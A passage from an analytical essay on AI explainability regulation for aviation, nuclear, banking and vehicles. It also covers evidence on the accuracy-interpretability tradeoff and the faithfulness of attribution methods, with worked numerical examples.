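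They may also get lighter duties. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the Omnibus, provide for the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where a product law in Section A offers equivalent protection. For example, the Commission could decide that the instructions required by device law make some of those in Article 13 unnecessary. Dropping the duty to make outputs interpretable should be harder to justify, because a general duty to supply instructions doesn't necessarily achieve the same thing.

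**Aviation.** Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. These requirements include Articles 12 to 14 but not Article 86. The Act therefore gives airline passengers no right to an explanation, and manufacturers will have to follow whatever version of Articles 12 to 14 ends up in EASA's rules.

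Annex III of the EU AI Act does not mention nuclear plants, but it covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This seems to include an AI safety component in a reactor that feeds the grid, but probably not one in a research reactor or a waste store.

Even in a power reactor, whether an AI counts as a safety component may depend on what it does. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI that monitors for leaks would fit this description. An AI that controls the flow of cooling water might not, because the plant can't run without that control, even though its failure could be more dangerous. Operators would need Commission guidance or a court ruling to be sure.

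The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the new recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation or efficiency don't have one. The turbine-maintenance AI in the nuclear regulators' example would probably fall outside the definition, even though it indirectly affects reactor safety.

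Providers can't always avoid the duties by how they state a system's purpose. Paul Weiss reports that, under Commission guidance, AI in a regulated product can also be high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail. That should cover a device marketed as a convenience that could injure a patient if it failed. It may not cover the turbine tool, because a power plant isn't a regulated product in this sense.

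The obligations for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses including credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Until then, a European operator of an AI system in a power plant will rely mainly on the existing safety rules for the plant.

### Banking: validate the model and explain the refusal

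Banking supervisors have regulated statistical models for decades because an error in one can affect thousands of loans. They require independent validation when banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Supervisors mostly rely on guidance for other models.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US agencies in April 2026, divides validation into three parts: checking that the model's design is sound, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number should usually fall within about 28 of that. 300 defaults would be strong evidence that something is wrong, though the cause might be a recession, which makes many borrowers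 default together, rather than the model.

Banks can make this comparison regularly, which nuclear operators can't do for rare accidents. But it covers only people who received loans, so if the model wrongly rejects someone, the bank never learns that they would have repaid. The applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, but they need to know why they were refused in order to spot it.

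In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles credit applicants to specific reasons for a denial, and a lender can't just say that they failed to reach the required score. InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned lenders to give "specific and accurate reasons" even when they use complex AI. The official commentary on the regulation also requires the reasons to reflect the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This makes a form of faithfulness binding, which is rare in the rules for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants.

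The required explanation can be as short as "length of credit history", and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also accepts more than one way to choose the main reasons. For example, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or it may compare the applicant with everyone who applied.

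The choice can change the answer. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and gets 45.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| Use of existing credit | 15 | 27 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 75 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 12 points on use of existing credit when compared with people who just passed, and 15 points on credit history when compared with all applicants. The model scored both factors, but the first reason is more useful to someone who wants to apply again, since they can pay down a credit card but can't quickly lengthen their credit history. SHAP also depends on a baseline, so a lender that uses it to find reasons in a black-box model must also choose a comparison group.

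### The proposal for explainability waivers

A model is harder to validate when nobody can understand how it works. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few of the guidelines mentioned explainability, but many implicitly required it by expecting boards to understand the models, developers to document the models' logic, and independent validators to check that the design was sound. Meeting all of these expectations can be difficult with a deep neural network. The guidelines also called for closer scrutiny of complex models, which are the hardest to explain, when they are put to high-risk uses.

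Models bought from outside companies add to the problem because the seller may keep the design secret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that regulators disagreed on what a bank should do in that case. The United Arab Emirates required a bank to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the bank didn't fully understand it, while Japan's guidelines accepted that validation might have to rely on the best information available.

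The paper suggests that supervisors first ask a bank to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a range of scenarios. If the complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly better", supervisors could let the bank use it even though it doesn't fully meet the standard for explainability. They would do this only if the shortfall was limited, and would take account of how risky the use was. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

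For models that set a bank's own capital requirement, the paper suggests tighter limits. Supervisors could allow them only for certain kinds of loan, or apply a stricter output floor. A floor limits how far a bank can reduce its requirement by using its own model. Under Basel III, the international banking standard, it is 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its own model gives €60 billion, and it must hold capital worth 8% of the total:

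- With no floor, it needs €4.8 billion.
- With a 72.5% floor, it needs €5.8 billion.
- With an illustrative 85% floor for an opaque model, it needs €6.8 billion.

The floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, whether or not anyone can explain the error. It also reduces the bank's reward for building a better model. It does not protect an applicant whom a credit model wrongly rejects, so supervisors would need other safeguards for consumers.

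The proposal's weak point is its condition that the explainability gap be "limited". A supervisor would need to measure the gap, yet Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted metric exists for whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also don't specify how much better the complex model has to perform. Two supervisors could therefore apply the same test and reach opposite decisions. The paper gives its authors' views and isn't policy, but its conditions are more concrete than anything in the AI Act.

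### US guidance has moved the other way

US agencies have since reduced what they ask banks to explain to supervisors. The paper had cited a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The handbook called for judging whether a model's explainability was appropriate for its use. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the handbook and the 2011 guidance it built on.

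The Federal Reserve's replacement guidance, described above, presents "interpretability measures" as one practical option for assessing a model's design, and comparison with other models as another. A bank could therefore compare its neural network with a simpler model instead of trying to explain it. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

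The OCC (2026) addressed those systems in November with a framework for its bank examiners, which also calls AI "super intelligence". It lets banks grade a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the system's authority and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its sophistication. A simple program that can send payments could therefore rank as riskier than an advanced language model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as just one of the factors a bank may consider, and notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

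US lenders must still give applicants reasons for refusing credit, and US law is now much firmer about this duty than about what a bank should be able to explain to its supervisor.

### Vehicles: argue that the system is safe

Vehicle regulators ask for an explanation of why the whole system is safe. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* identifies two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Regulation No. 185 suits countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale. The Global Technical Regulation is also open to countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it binds manufacturers only once a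 country writes it into national law.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after sale. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules don't prescribe a single performance metric.

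One small part of a safety case might claim that a car can stop for a pedestrian at night. The manufacturer could start from the stopping distance:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) needs about 21 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 31 metres. The manufacturer has to show that the car detects pedestrians at least that far away in the rain. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of clothing, lighting and movement, while track and road tests check whether the simulation is realistic.

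This argument requires the manufacturer to explain why the chosen scenarios are enough, but not how the neural network recognises a pedestrian. Justifying the scenarios is difficult because the network may fail in one that nobody thought of. An explanation of the network might help. If a saliency map suggested that the network relied on seeing legs, engineers would know to test it with people in long coats or behind parked cars.

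Users need some explanation too. Draft guidance on the UN rules covers how the system interacts with users, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A passenger needs to know where the car can drive itself and what will happen if it can't continue. This is mostly transparency about the system's abilities and limits, and few passengers could make use of an explanation of each steering decision.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, gives manufacturers a more detailed method. It covers safety requirements for the AI, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that the AI is safe enough. The specification is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

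When something goes wrong, investigators depend on recorded data. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, requires these cars to record events such as the system turning on, asking the driver to take over or beginning an emergency manoeuvre. This record helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the software acted as it did.

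More detailed logs can bring investigators much closer to the cause. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Investigators could identify that design fault from the recorded classifications and predicted paths, without explaining how the neural network had reached each classification.

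## Does explainability cost accuracy?

Explaining a model after training, for example with a SHAP chart, doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the model stays the same. Accuracy can fall only when a developer uses an inherently interpretable model instead of a black-box one. For data in tables, such as sensor readings or patient records, the loss is often small or zero, although there are exceptions. For images and free text, it is usually much larger. A well-known chart that shows interpretability always reducing accuracy was not drawn from data.

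### The DARPA chart

The chart comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In August 2016 the agency invited researchers to propose ways of making machine learning more explainable. Its invitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The next day, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective applicants a chart with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Neural networks are at the top left, decision trees at the bottom right, and other techniques in between. Neither axis has numbers, and the chart is labeled "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea.

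This was reasonable for DARPA's purpose. The agency wanted to pay for methods that would be more explainable and still accurate, and the chart showed applicants where the new methods should go. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reprinted the chart as "a notional graph". DARPA's 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek), kept the label and dated the techniques to about 2016.

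Other papers make the same claim without the caveat. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) presents the downward trend as a general pattern across types of model. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) states that black-box models outperform interpretable ones in science and engineering, as background to an argument about learning from what black-box models discover.

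The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long disputed this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that the chart is not based on data and that it is unclear which algorithms a real version would compare. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would partly measure 34 years of progress in computing. She adds that anyone can produce a tradeoff artificially by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse.

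These objections show that the chart is not evidence. They don't show that the claim is false, which depends on theory and experiments.

### What theory predicts

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They treat a demand for it as a limit on which models a training procedure may choose from, whatever the reason for the limit. The error rate on new cases then has two parts:

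error rate = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the permitted class. Estimation error is the extra error that results when limited data keeps the developer from finding that model. With few examples, a training procedure can easily pick a model that fits chance patterns in the data.

Restricting the class of models can never reduce the approximation error. If a developer may use any model, the best one available can't be worse than the best decision tree. In a made-up example, the best possible neural network for detecting pump faults is wrong 5% of the time, and the best short decision tree is wrong 7% of the time. However, the restriction can reduce the estimation error, since a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

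| Model | Error rate with few records | Error rate with many records |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5% + 6% = 11% | 5% + 0.5% = 5.5% |
| Short decision tree | 7% + 2% = 9% | 7% + 0.2% = 7.2% |

With few records the readable model is more accurate. With many records the developer pays 1.7 percentage points for readability.

Statistical theory also gives a rough idea of how many records are enough. A standard upper limit on the estimation error is roughly proportional to

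√(capacity of the class ÷ number of training examples)

Capacity here means the largest number of examples that models in the class could label in every possible way. Reducing capacity to a quarter halves the upper limit on error, as does using four times as much data. The actual error may be far below the limit.

The advantage of a small class of models can disappear faster when the right answer is seldom in doubt. If the best neural network makes almost no errors and the best readable model makes many, the network's estimation error may shrink in proportion to 1 ÷ examples rather than 1 ÷ √examples. Ten times as much data then cuts the limit on that error by a factor of ten instead of about three. This probably applies to many image tasks, since a clear photograph leaves little doubt about whether it shows a runway.

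A readable model can also be harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and D, or E and F". Finding an accurate rule of this form can take impractically long, while a much longer, less readable rule that is equally accurate is easy to find. So when a developer reports that a readable model performed badly, there may still be a better one that the search missed.

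### The Rashomon set

In theory, explainability can reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it. Rudin argues that it often leaves accuracy unchanged, because many datasets permit a large number of equally good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a class that perform about as well as the best one.

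The main example from Rudin and colleagues uses data that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, supplied for a 2018 contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. The models use 23 facts about each borrower to predict who will default. On test data, an eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, were right 72.3% of the time. Logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, reached 73.1%, and an additive model that the researchers class as interpretable reached 73.8%. Each model's accuracy typically varied by about two percentage points across the ten test sets, so these differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven end points, which an algorithm found in eight seconds, was about 72% accurate.

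All of these models are wrong about more than a quarter of borrowers. Two people with the same credit history may behave differently, and no model can predict this from their histories. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains how such noise favours simple models:

1. Noise makes outcomes vary more, so a model's measured performance depends more on which examples happen to be in the data.
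2. Complex models then do much better on the training data than on new data.
3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In that class, a larger share of the models perform about as well as the best.

Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform well, is large, it probably includes some models that people can read. The supporting proof is geometric and assumes that every complex model has a simple counterpart that behaves almost identically. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain four separate clusters of complex models, and each cluster includes the simple counterpart of the model at its centre, then at least four simple models perform well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which an analyst can know that a simple, accurate model exists before finding it.

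The crucial assumption is that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. This is plausible when only a few inputs matter and the outcome changes smoothly with them, but much less so when the answer depends on thousands of inputs in combination. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accordingly limits the claim to noisy problems, mostly with data in tables, and accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language.

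Rudin also argues that readable models can raise accuracy. In a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City, the data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records from the 19th century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the power company's engineers could understand the team's models, they could point out problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions. A benchmark with fixed data would not measure this gain. Post-hoc explanations can also prompt this kind of repair, as LIME could with the classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

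The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn about the world from an explanation of a model. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input in the credit data, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk. This raised the boosted trees' loss (a measure of how wrong their predictions are) by 18%, but the additive model's loss by only 1%. A faithful explanation would describe only what one model relies on, and an equally accurate model might rely on something else.

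### A test on pumps at a nuclear plant

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (2023), Walker, Agarwal and colleagues tested the tradeoff at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, using data from the Salem nuclear plant on the Delaware River. Large pumps push river water through the plant's condensers, which cool the steam leaving the turbines. Grass and debris can build up in the condensers' waterboxes. This fouling reduces the flow and can force the plant to cut its output or shut down. This water system isn't safety-related, so the direct risks were lost electricity sales and repair costs.

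The researchers had 220,702 records from between 2009 and 2020, of which 174,413 came from healthy conditions and 46,289 from fouling. Each record contained seven inputs, such as motor current, temperatures and the week of the year. The six types of model were:

- a neural network
- XGBoost, a form of boosted trees
- a decision tree
- a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum
- a Bayesian classifier, which combines the probabilities suggested by each input
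- nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar past records

The report treats the last four as explainable in themselves, and says that the neural network and XGBoost need post-hoc explanations.

Walker and colleagues tried many settings for each type of model, such as the depth of the tree or the number of layers in the network, and reported median scores. In one test they split the records at random. This test is fairly easy, because records from the same pump a few hours apart can end up in both the training and test data. In a harder test they divided the twelve pumps into six pairs, trained the models on some pairs and tested them on the others. These tests used at most 84,678 of the records.

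The table gives the median recall when the researchers trained on five pairs and tested on the sixth. They varied the ratio of healthy to fouling records by discarding some healthy ones.

| Model | 1 healthy per fault | 2 healthy per fault | 3 healthy per fault | 5 healthy per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
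| Bayesian classifier | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

With balanced data, the decision tree did slightly better than the neural network, and enlarging the network didn't improve it significantly. When the researchers trained the models on only one pair of pumps, the Bayesian classifier scored 0.97, the tree 0.95 and the network 0.94. This fits the theory that simple models can cope better with scarce data, but the linear classifier, also a simple model, scored only 0.81.

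When the data had five healthy records for every fault, the typical tree labelled every record healthy, which would still make it 83% accurate at that ratio. The neural network's median recall was still 0.82. Walker and colleagues conclude that simple and complex models perform comparably on balanced, well-processed data, and that complex models may do better otherwise.

The decision tree had the highest median recall in the balanced test. The report's summary doesn't mention this result and describes an "inherent trade-off" in which the most explainable methods, such as decision trees, are the least accurate.

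The tree's collapse may be due more to the settings the researchers allowed than to its readability. A decision tree repeatedly splits records into groups and labels each final group according to its majority. In this experiment, a tree could split only groups that held a minimum share of the training data. The allowed minimum ranged from 10% to 50%, which is very high.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 fouling records and 5,000 healthy ones, and the tree can split a group only if it holds at least 40% of all records, or 2,400. The first split puts 900 fouling records and 1,100 healthy ones into one group, which is too small to split again. Most of its records are healthy, so the tree labels the whole group healthy and misses all 900 faults. If the data had contained only 1,000 healthy records, the same split would have put about 220 of them into this group. Most of the group would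 then have been fouling records, and the tree would have caught all 900.

The report lists no similar limit for the other five models. A tree that could split smaller groups, or that was trained with a higher penalty for missed faults than for false alarms, might have scored as well as the network, but only a new experiment could confirm this. An engineer with five healthy records for every fault could also discard four of every five healthy records, which is how Walker and colleagues originally balanced the data. The decision tree's scores of 0.98 and 0.00 therefore come from the same pumps, with the data prepared differently. However, a model trained after discarding healthy records overestimates how often faults occur in the plant and may raise too many false alarms.

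The scores may measure precision rather than recall, because the report defines recall as the share of records labelled as fouling that were truly fouling, which is the usual definition of precision. The report's stated aims don't show which was measured, since they include both reducing false alarms, which precision reflects, and finding every case of fouling, which recall reflects. The tree's score in the balanced test therefore means either that it missed 2% of fouling records (recall) or that 2% of its alarms were false (precision).

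Neither precision nor recall is enough alone, because a model can get perfect recall by always sounding the alarm, or perfect precision by sounding it once, correctly. The medians also describe typical settings, whereas a plant would install the best version of whichever model it chose. The tree's and neural network's scores varied more with their settings than the other models' scores did, so their medians may be a poor guide to their best versions. The Idaho test is therefore good evidence that the tradeoff does not always apply, but weak evidence about how the best tree and the best network would compare at Salem.

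### Other data in tables

Comparisons on other tabular datasets show a similar mixture of small and large gaps. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early study in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which interpretable models had a limited loss in performance. But a small average loss can hide a large one on a particular task, so it helps to check the results for each dataset.

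*XNNTab* (2025) compares a neural network designed to be interpretable with five common models on seven datasets. Results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the possible labels. The dataset codes come from the paper.

| Dataset | Best black box | Better of decision tree and logistic regression | Gap | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 | 0.700 |
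| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 | 0.752 |
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 | 0.795 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 | 0.948 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 | 0.955 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 | 0.634 |

On three of the datasets, a simple model comes within 0.03 of the best black box. On GE the gap is 0.19, which would be a serious loss of performance in a safety system.

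Accuracy depends as much on which readable model is chosen as on whether the model is readable or opaque. On CA, the decision tree scored 0.932 and logistic regression 0.358. A developer who tried only logistic regression would have reported a gap of 0.616, when requiring a readable model lowered the score by at most 0.042. The new network closes nearly all of the gap on GE but remains 0.064 behind on CO. These results come from the network's developers, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that comparisons made to introduce a new model can unintentionally favour it.

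Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They compared these methods only with each other, not with black boxes, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. But the results show how hard it can be to find the best one. The methods ranked fairly consistently when the task was to predict a number, such as a temperature, and the researchers could predict from a dataset's characteristics which methods would do well. For tasks with two possible labels, such as "healthy" and "failing", the ranking wasn't stable and their predictions were unreliable. A developer facing a yes-or-no task should therefore try several interpretable models before concluding that using one would sacrifice much accuracy. This takes computing time, especially with methods that search for very compact models, which Billa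 and colleagues found take significantly longer to train.

When an interpretable model is much less accurate than a black-box model, it is often because inputs matter in combination. Generalised additive models give each input its own curve and add up the results, so an engineer can look at the curve for vibration and see how much each reading adds to the risk. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that these models remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones, but perform worse when complicated interactions between inputs dominate.

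Suppose a vibration reading of 0.7 is normal for a pump at full speed but means that a bearing is failing at low speed. An additive model has to add the same amount of risk for that reading at every speed. If it adds enough to catch the failing bearing, it may also raise false alarms at full speed. A short decision tree can solve this by checking the speed first. But if the meaning of a reading depends on ten others, the tree needs too many branches for anyone to follow.

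Even on tabular data, the most accurate models are often fairly complex. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on such data. This contradicts the DARPA chart, which ranks deep learning as the most accurate, but it doesn't show that readable models are more accurate, because a person can't follow the hundreds of trees in a boosted model at once.

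### Images and free text

Readable models perform poorly on images because a single pixel carries almost no information. A points score for an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels could give each pixel a weight, but a crack that moved ten pixels to the left would fall on different weights and get a different score. To recognise the crack's shape wherever it appears, the model would need to combine many pixels in many positions. A score with a million weights wouldn't be readable anyway. In the terms of the theory, the best readable model has a high approximation error, which more data can't reduce.

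The same problem affects text. A points score that counts words in a radiology report would add points for "fracture" whether the report says "fracture of the left wrist" or "no sign of a fracture". Subtracting points for "no" would fix the second case but wrongly lower the score for "no change to the known fracture". The rule-based version of OncoFlow, the cancer tool in the UK's AI Airlock, had similar trouble with reports written in different ways.

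Rudin acknowledged in 2018 that deep learning greatly improves performance on images. In the 2025 argument's terms, image tasks have little noise, because whether a picture contains a chair is not a matter of chance. Many good neural networks may still exist for such a task, but a short decision tree or points-based score can't closely approximate any of them.

The tradeoff therefore varies among safety-critical uses. The evidence gives good reason to expect a readable model to come close in accuracy for pump monitoring or credit scoring, but not for a camera that finds runways or software that finds fractures. Medical images with doubtful diagnoses fall in between, because the labels are noisy but a readable model still can't use the pixels.

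Dividing a system into modules, as the nuclear regulators suggest, can confine the black box to the part of the task that needs it, without requiring a less accurate model. For example, a neural network could mark the edges of the runway in a camera image, and geometry could then be used to calculate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. A person can check the geometry and compare the marked edges with the image without knowing how the network found them.

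### Models that are partly readable

Some researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of a neural network by making only its last step readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds this way. It compares a clay-coloured sparrow's head, throat and feathers with parts of its training images and adds up the similarities. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the displayed matches are part of the network's calculation. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concludes from work of this kind that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult image benchmarks.

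Whether this disproves the tradeoff depends on what counts as interpretable. The network also learns how to measure similarity, and that measure remains hard to understand. If the network were used on X-rays, it could show a radiologist an earlier fracture that resembles the current image, but the radiologist might not be able to tell whether the network matched the images because of the shape of the crack or because the same machine produced both.

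*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a similar approach to tables. It starts from TabICL, a large neural network trained in advance to handle many different tables, and replaces the final step with a weighted average of the outcomes of known examples. If three past pump records have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two ended in failure, the predicted chance of failure is 0.5 + 0.3 = 80%. The method was 82.88% accurate on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of TabICL.

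An engineer could look up those three records and judge whether they resemble the current one. This check is useful, and making it possible reduces accuracy almost not at all. But the neural network still sets the weights, so the engineer can't see why the first record counted for more than the third.

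## Do explanations describe what the model does?

Explanations often describe part of what a model does, but no common method is reliable enough for a certifier to accept its results untested. Feature attributions can identify important inputs better than chance, but they may do no better than chance at predicting whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. Language models' written reasoning often leaves out the information that changed the answer. An inherently interpretable model avoids these problems only if people understand its inputs and the model is small enough for them to follow.

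### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers test explanations of a neural network's output by changing the model or its inputs in a way that should have a predictable effect. They use this indirect method because nobody has a list of the true reasons for the output to check an explanation against.

Scrambling the weights of the fracture software erases what it learned about fractures, so its saliency map for a given X-ray should change. If the map still outlines the bone, it is probably just tracing edges in the image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes adding random noise to a network's layers as a common check of this kind. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a related test, from Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, that randomises the labels in the training data. A network trained on X-rays with random labels can only memorise those labels, so its maps should differ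 from those of a network trained on the correct ones.

Saliency methods did poorly in early tests. Adebayo and colleagues randomised much of a network and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same map. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tried eight saliency methods on chest X-rays, using weight randomisation and other tests, and every method failed at least one. Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still misdescribe the model.

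**Deleting inputs.** In a deletion test, the researcher removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and records how quickly the output changes. A faithful ranking should change the output faster than a random order does, though this is a low standard for a safety system. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran this test on forecasts for 30 sales series, and the attributions clearly beat random order on average. But the advantage varied so much between series that its standard deviation was about as large as its mean.

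A model usually needs a value for every input, so a researcher who deletes a reading has to replace it with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects which attribution method appears most faithful. The earlier pump formula, 0.2 + 0.5 × vibration + 0.3 × temperature, illustrates why. Suppose vibration is 0.5 and temperature is 0.75.

| Replacement for the deleted reading | Drop in score without vibration | Drop in score without temperature |
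|---|---|---|
| Its average (0.4 for vibration, 0.5 for temperature) | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Zero | 0.25 | 0.225 |

Temperature matters more in the first row and vibration in the second. A running pump may also never produce a reading of zero, in which case the test measures how the model behaves on unrealistic data.

Tests of faithfulness can also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent. One removes the inputs named in the explanation, and another keeps only those inputs. Suppose an alarm sounds if a motor's vibration and temperature are both high, or if a bearing's are, and all four readings are high. One explanation names the two motor readings, and a second names the two vibration readings. If the researcher keeps only the named readings, the first explanation looks better, because the motor readings are enough to sound the alarm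 and the vibration readings are not. The second looks better if the researcher removes the named readings, because the alarm stops without the vibration readings but still sounds without the motor readings.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds such reversals among measures that researchers already use, and notes that they make auditors' work harder. If a regulator asked for a faithfulness score without specifying the test, a manufacturer could choose the one on which its product scored best.

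### What attributions cannot show

Some limits on feature attribution are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the same contribution as it would alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to an input along a path from a baseline to the actual reading.

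For a model with one input, completeness is enough to determine the contribution:

contribution = current score − average score

If a pump's score is 0.7 and the average is 0.4, SHAP gives vibration a contribution of 0.3. Two networks with the same current and average scores get the same contribution, even though slightly more vibration might raise the score in one and lower it in the other. A technician who takes a positive contribution to mean that more vibration increases the risk would be wrong about the network where it lowers the score.

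Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with an input. For the models on which this works worst,

chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

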